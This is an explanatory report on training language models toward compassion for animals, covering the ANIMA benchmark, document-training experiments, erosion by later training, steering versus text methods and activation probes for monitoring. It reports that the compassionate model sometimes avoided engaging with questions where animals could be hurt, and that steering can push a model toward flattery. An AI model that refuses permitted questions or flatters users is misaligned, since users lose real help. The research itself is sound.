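CaML and Sentient Futures built the main test, Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA), which was called the Animal Harm Benchmark until May 2026. The version used here has 26 questions. In one, a city wants to move a colony of foxes out of a park and asks for good strategies. A language model marks each answer as pass or fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it offers less harmful alternatives. Answers that refuse to discuss the matter score poorly.

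As a control, the researchers trained a second copy of Llama on documents about urban density, a topic also associated with the political left. They generated these documents the same way as the animal documents. They then trained both copies on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers. The copy trained on animal documents scored 55.7% and the control scored 44.8%. Document training in general can't explain this 11-point difference.

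A separate experiment compared the animal documents with questions and compassionate answers about animals. The next table puts the two experiments together.

| Training text | Before unrelated training | After 2,500 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Questions and answers about animals | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
| Animal documents (control experiment) | – | – | 55.7% |
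| Urban density documents (control experiment) | – | – | 44.8% |

Training on documents worked far better at first than training on questions and answers, but the difference had almost disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison was also uneven, since the model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents and only 0.19 million tokens of answers. The two experiments suggest that caring text has a lasting effect compared with text on another subject, but that the document format adds little in the end.

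Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to compassion. General instruction training alone raised the base Llama model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, presumably because the model learned to answer questions properly. The urban density control is therefore more informative than the drop from 76.8%.

The animal documents also increased the model's compassion towards people. It scored significantly higher than the control on questions about people, such as how to make a homeless person stop asking for money outside an office, both before and after instruction training (p = 0.007 and 0.009). But the test had only a handful of questions, and with so little instruction training, both models often drifted into gibberish.

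The control did significantly better on one of the 13 criteria, giving more practical recommendations for reducing harm. The researchers suspect that the compassionate model sometimes avoided engaging with a question if animals could be hurt. A robot with that tendency might be so reluctant to do the wrong thing for the old man that it did nothing.

The choice of judge is also a concern, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and marked the answers. Nobody has checked its marks against those of human experts. When the researchers had three models generate the documents, Gemini's led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast's. They suggest that Gemini writes better data for this purpose, but Gemini may give higher marks to answers that resemble its own writing. Having a different model mark the same answers would help settle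 this. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* article reports that, on another benchmark, 3,000 such documents raised Llama's score from 0.555, the worst of any model tested, to 0.723, the best. That result also comes from CaML's own research.

### What would undo it

Later training on general helpfulness is the clearest threat to compassion. As the previous section described, fine-tuning on helpfulness data eroded compassion, while fine-tuning on code did not. Reinforcement learning did more damage with less data. When Seawell and colleagues used 1,500 examples, the score on a newer version of ANIMA fell from 60.2% to 15.4% with helpfulness data and to 30.3% with code. Training on code is therefore safe only with some training methods. The two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models, so the gap may not come from the data alone.

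Some of the loss after helpfulness fine-tuning probably came from general damage to the model. The model's score on control questions, which check that it doesn't extend moral concern to things that plainly can't suffer, dropped from 56% to 22%. The helpfulness dataset is also known for its errors.

Commercial assistants go through much more of both kinds of training than these models did. CaML (2026) calls the erosion a useful negative result and treats preserving the effect as an open problem. The obvious remedy seems to be mixing compassionate examples into the helpfulness data, which Seawell and colleagues list only as an idea to test.

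### Choosing a method

The table compares the main options. "Weights" means that the developer must be able to change the model's weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning on their closed models, so developers can sometimes train a model on text even when they can't access its activations. Ibrahim and colleagues trained GPT-4o to be warm this way.

| Method | Data | Access | Cost | Reversibility | Precision | Tested durability |
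|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A few sentences | Text only | Almost none | Delete the prompt | Depends on wording | Weakens in long chats and when users object |
| Run-time steering | From 2 prompts to a few hundred pairs | Activations | Low, plus tuning | Immediate | Fine control of strength, but moves overlapping traits | Compassionate wording held for ten turns while on |
| Weight edit | Same as steering | Weights | Low, no training | Restore the old weights | Scales one direction | Mixed for brevity, untested for care |
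| Training towards target activations | Ordinary text and two prompts | Weights and activations | One short training run | Remove the add-on | Depends on the target | Untested for care |
| Fine-tuning with a vector added | A vector and training data | Weights and activations | One training run | Restore the old weights | Depends on the vector | Untested for care |
| Character training | A constitution, about 500 prompts and 12,000 transcripts | Weights and a larger model | Two training runs | Remove the add-on | Set by the constitution, with side effects | Resists instructions to drop it, weakens in tasks |
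| Document training | About 2,500 to 5,400 documents | Weights | One training run | Remove the add-on | Broad, spreads from animals to people | 11 points above control after 5,000 examples |

Steering is better for finding out what one wants. A researcher can build a vector from a few dozen pairs, try ten strengths, see that the model has started to flatter people, and throw the vector away. With character training, each attempt would require writing a new constitution and training again. An operator can also switch steering off when a user asks for plain facts.

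The evidence favors text training when the trait has to last. The 11-point gain is a direct measurement of compassion after further training, and the evidence on weight edits includes no comparable measurement. Text can also show a model what to do in particular situations. For example, a developer can write stories in which a robot stops for a lost man but drives past one who is resting. A single fixed vector can't easily make that distinction.

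But neither approach has produced much evidence about how models act. ANIMA scores written answers, and the character tests measure style. HarvestBench, a tractor simulation that CaML also built, would be a good test for document-trained models.

*Persona cartography* describes a trade-off between methods that need few resources but are brittle and methods that are robust but inflexible. It argues for weight changes that an operator could still adjust at run time. Until such a method exists for care, a developer could combine steering with text training. Steering would help to define care, text training would make the model caring, and light steering at run time could make up for what later training removes.

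### Checking a text-trained model with probes

Probes are useful even to a developer who never uses steering. Training on caring text affects what a model is likely to write, and a probe can show how the model's activations changed to produce that effect.

The developer would compute directions for care, flattery and other traits in the original model, then run the same texts through the original and the trained model and compare the readings. Take the directions from the first toy model, v = (0.6, 0.8) for care and u = (1, 0) for flattery, and two models trained on different caring texts:

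| Model | Average activation | Care reading | Flattery reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 3 |
| Trained on text A | (4, 2.5) | 4.4 | 4 |
| Trained on text B | (6, 1) | 4.4 | 6 |

Each text raised the care reading by 1.8, but text B did so only by moving the model along the flattery direction. The developer should check text B for flattery before using it.

Training can also rotate the directions, so the old probe may give misleading readings. The developer can check for this by computing a new care direction from the trained model and taking its cosine similarity with the old one. If the two directions differ a lot, the developer should test both probes on new texts before trusting either. The developer should also run both models on the same texts, because the models' own replies would differ in length and style.

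Probes could help with two of the open questions above. When a loving model writes a plain email during a task, the classifier evaluates only the wording. A probe could show whether the model's activations still resemble those in its loving replies or have returned to those of the original model. Seawell and colleagues suspect that helpfulness training erodes compassion because helpfulness and compassion share internal representations, but they didn't examine those representations. Measuring activation along the care direction at intervals during that training would show whether it falls along with the compassion score.

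After release, the same readings can serve as a warning. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* article describes monitoring a model along that axis to detect when it starts to drift into another character. But a model could stay close to the default assistant without being caring. CaML has begun to examine how far the default assistant is from compassion. A robot's maker would want to log a care reading alongside the axis reading, and compare it with how often the robot stops.
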